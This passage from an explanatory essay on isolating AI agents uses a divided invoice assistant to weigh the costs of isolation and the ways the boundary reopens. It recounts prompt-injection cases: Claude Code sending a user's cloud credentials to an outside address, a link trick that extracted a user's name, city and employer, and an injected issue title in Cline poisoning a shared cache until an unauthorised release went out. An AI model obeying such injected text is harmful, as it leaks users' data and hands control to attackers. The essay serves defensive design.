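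The larger drawback is that a divided agent can't do some tasks that an undivided one could. Suppose a supplier writes that twenty of the brackets were faulty and offers a credit on the next order. An undivided agent could read the offer, find the order and propose a new amount, but here the reader can return only "other", so the bookkeeper has to handle the email. If half the emails are like this, the assistant isn't worth building. The company can add a type for credits and the checks it needs, as long as such emails are common enough to justify the work.

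A programmer has to design new fields and checks for each new task. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app's developer can choose its permissions in advance because the app has a fixed purpose, while a general agent gets a new task with every request. The invoice assistant is more like the phone app, so it couldn't compare suppliers' prices for Maria until a programmer had added that task.

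Isolation also makes software harder to run. Anthropic at first put all of Claude Cowork inside a virtual machine, but whenever the machine failed to start, users couldn't use Cowork at all. Anthropic then moved the agent's main loop outside and left only code execution inside. Customers' security teams also found that their monitoring software couldn't track activity inside the virtual machine.

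OpenAI warns that when controls make ordinary work too difficult, people turn to tools with fewer controls. The bookkeeper might paste an awkward email into a general assistant that can open the company's files. Anthropic tested something similar in February 2026, when a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt for Claude Code. The employee ran it, and in 24 of 25 repetitions Claude sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would have helped, because the instruction came from the user.

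### How the boundary could reopen

Features added later weakened qmail's design, and agents are easier to extend than mail servers. Many harnesses connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets users combine tools from different makers. Willison's example of the danger is GitHub's official MCP server, which by itself gave an agent the whole trifecta because it could read public messages from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

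A tool can also change after someone has approved it. OpenAI warns that an update may add a write function to a connector that now only reads data, and recommends blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them. In Claude Code, plugins can add MCP servers, so a project's configuration file doesn't list every server a session may load. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory but doesn't audit the security of any MCP server.

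Some exceptions exist because a strict boundary is inconvenient. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, according to *Sandboxing*. Administrators can turn off both exceptions. Claude Cowork originally ran local MCP servers inside its virtual machine, but Anthropic moved them out because some have to work with other programs on the computer.

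An exception to a rule can look harmless and still let an attacker extract data. Claude's chat application could open only web addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't make it put private data into an address. As an exception, it could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a website with a link for each letter and told Claude to spell out its user's name by following them. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way, and Anthropic has since removed the exception.

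The most instructive case for the invoice design is Cline, another coding agent. Its developers had Claude read strangers' problem reports in a process that had no access to the keys for publishing new versions, but that shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the process that published releases. Adnan Khan showed that an injection in a report's title could plant files in the cache, and that the release process, which had the keys, would later load them. Cline's developers didn't fix this promptly, and an attacker published an unauthorised version.

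A programmer could make the same mistake in the invoice assistant by storing the text of PDF files in a folder that the drafter also reads. Other requests would sound just as reasonable. Maria might want a "notes" field to make replies friendlier, but it would carry a supplier's sentences to the drafter. Suppliers might want to update their bank details by email, but automatic updates would let an email choose the bank account. The bookkeeper might want the reader to look up missing order numbers, which would give the reader access to other suppliers' orders.
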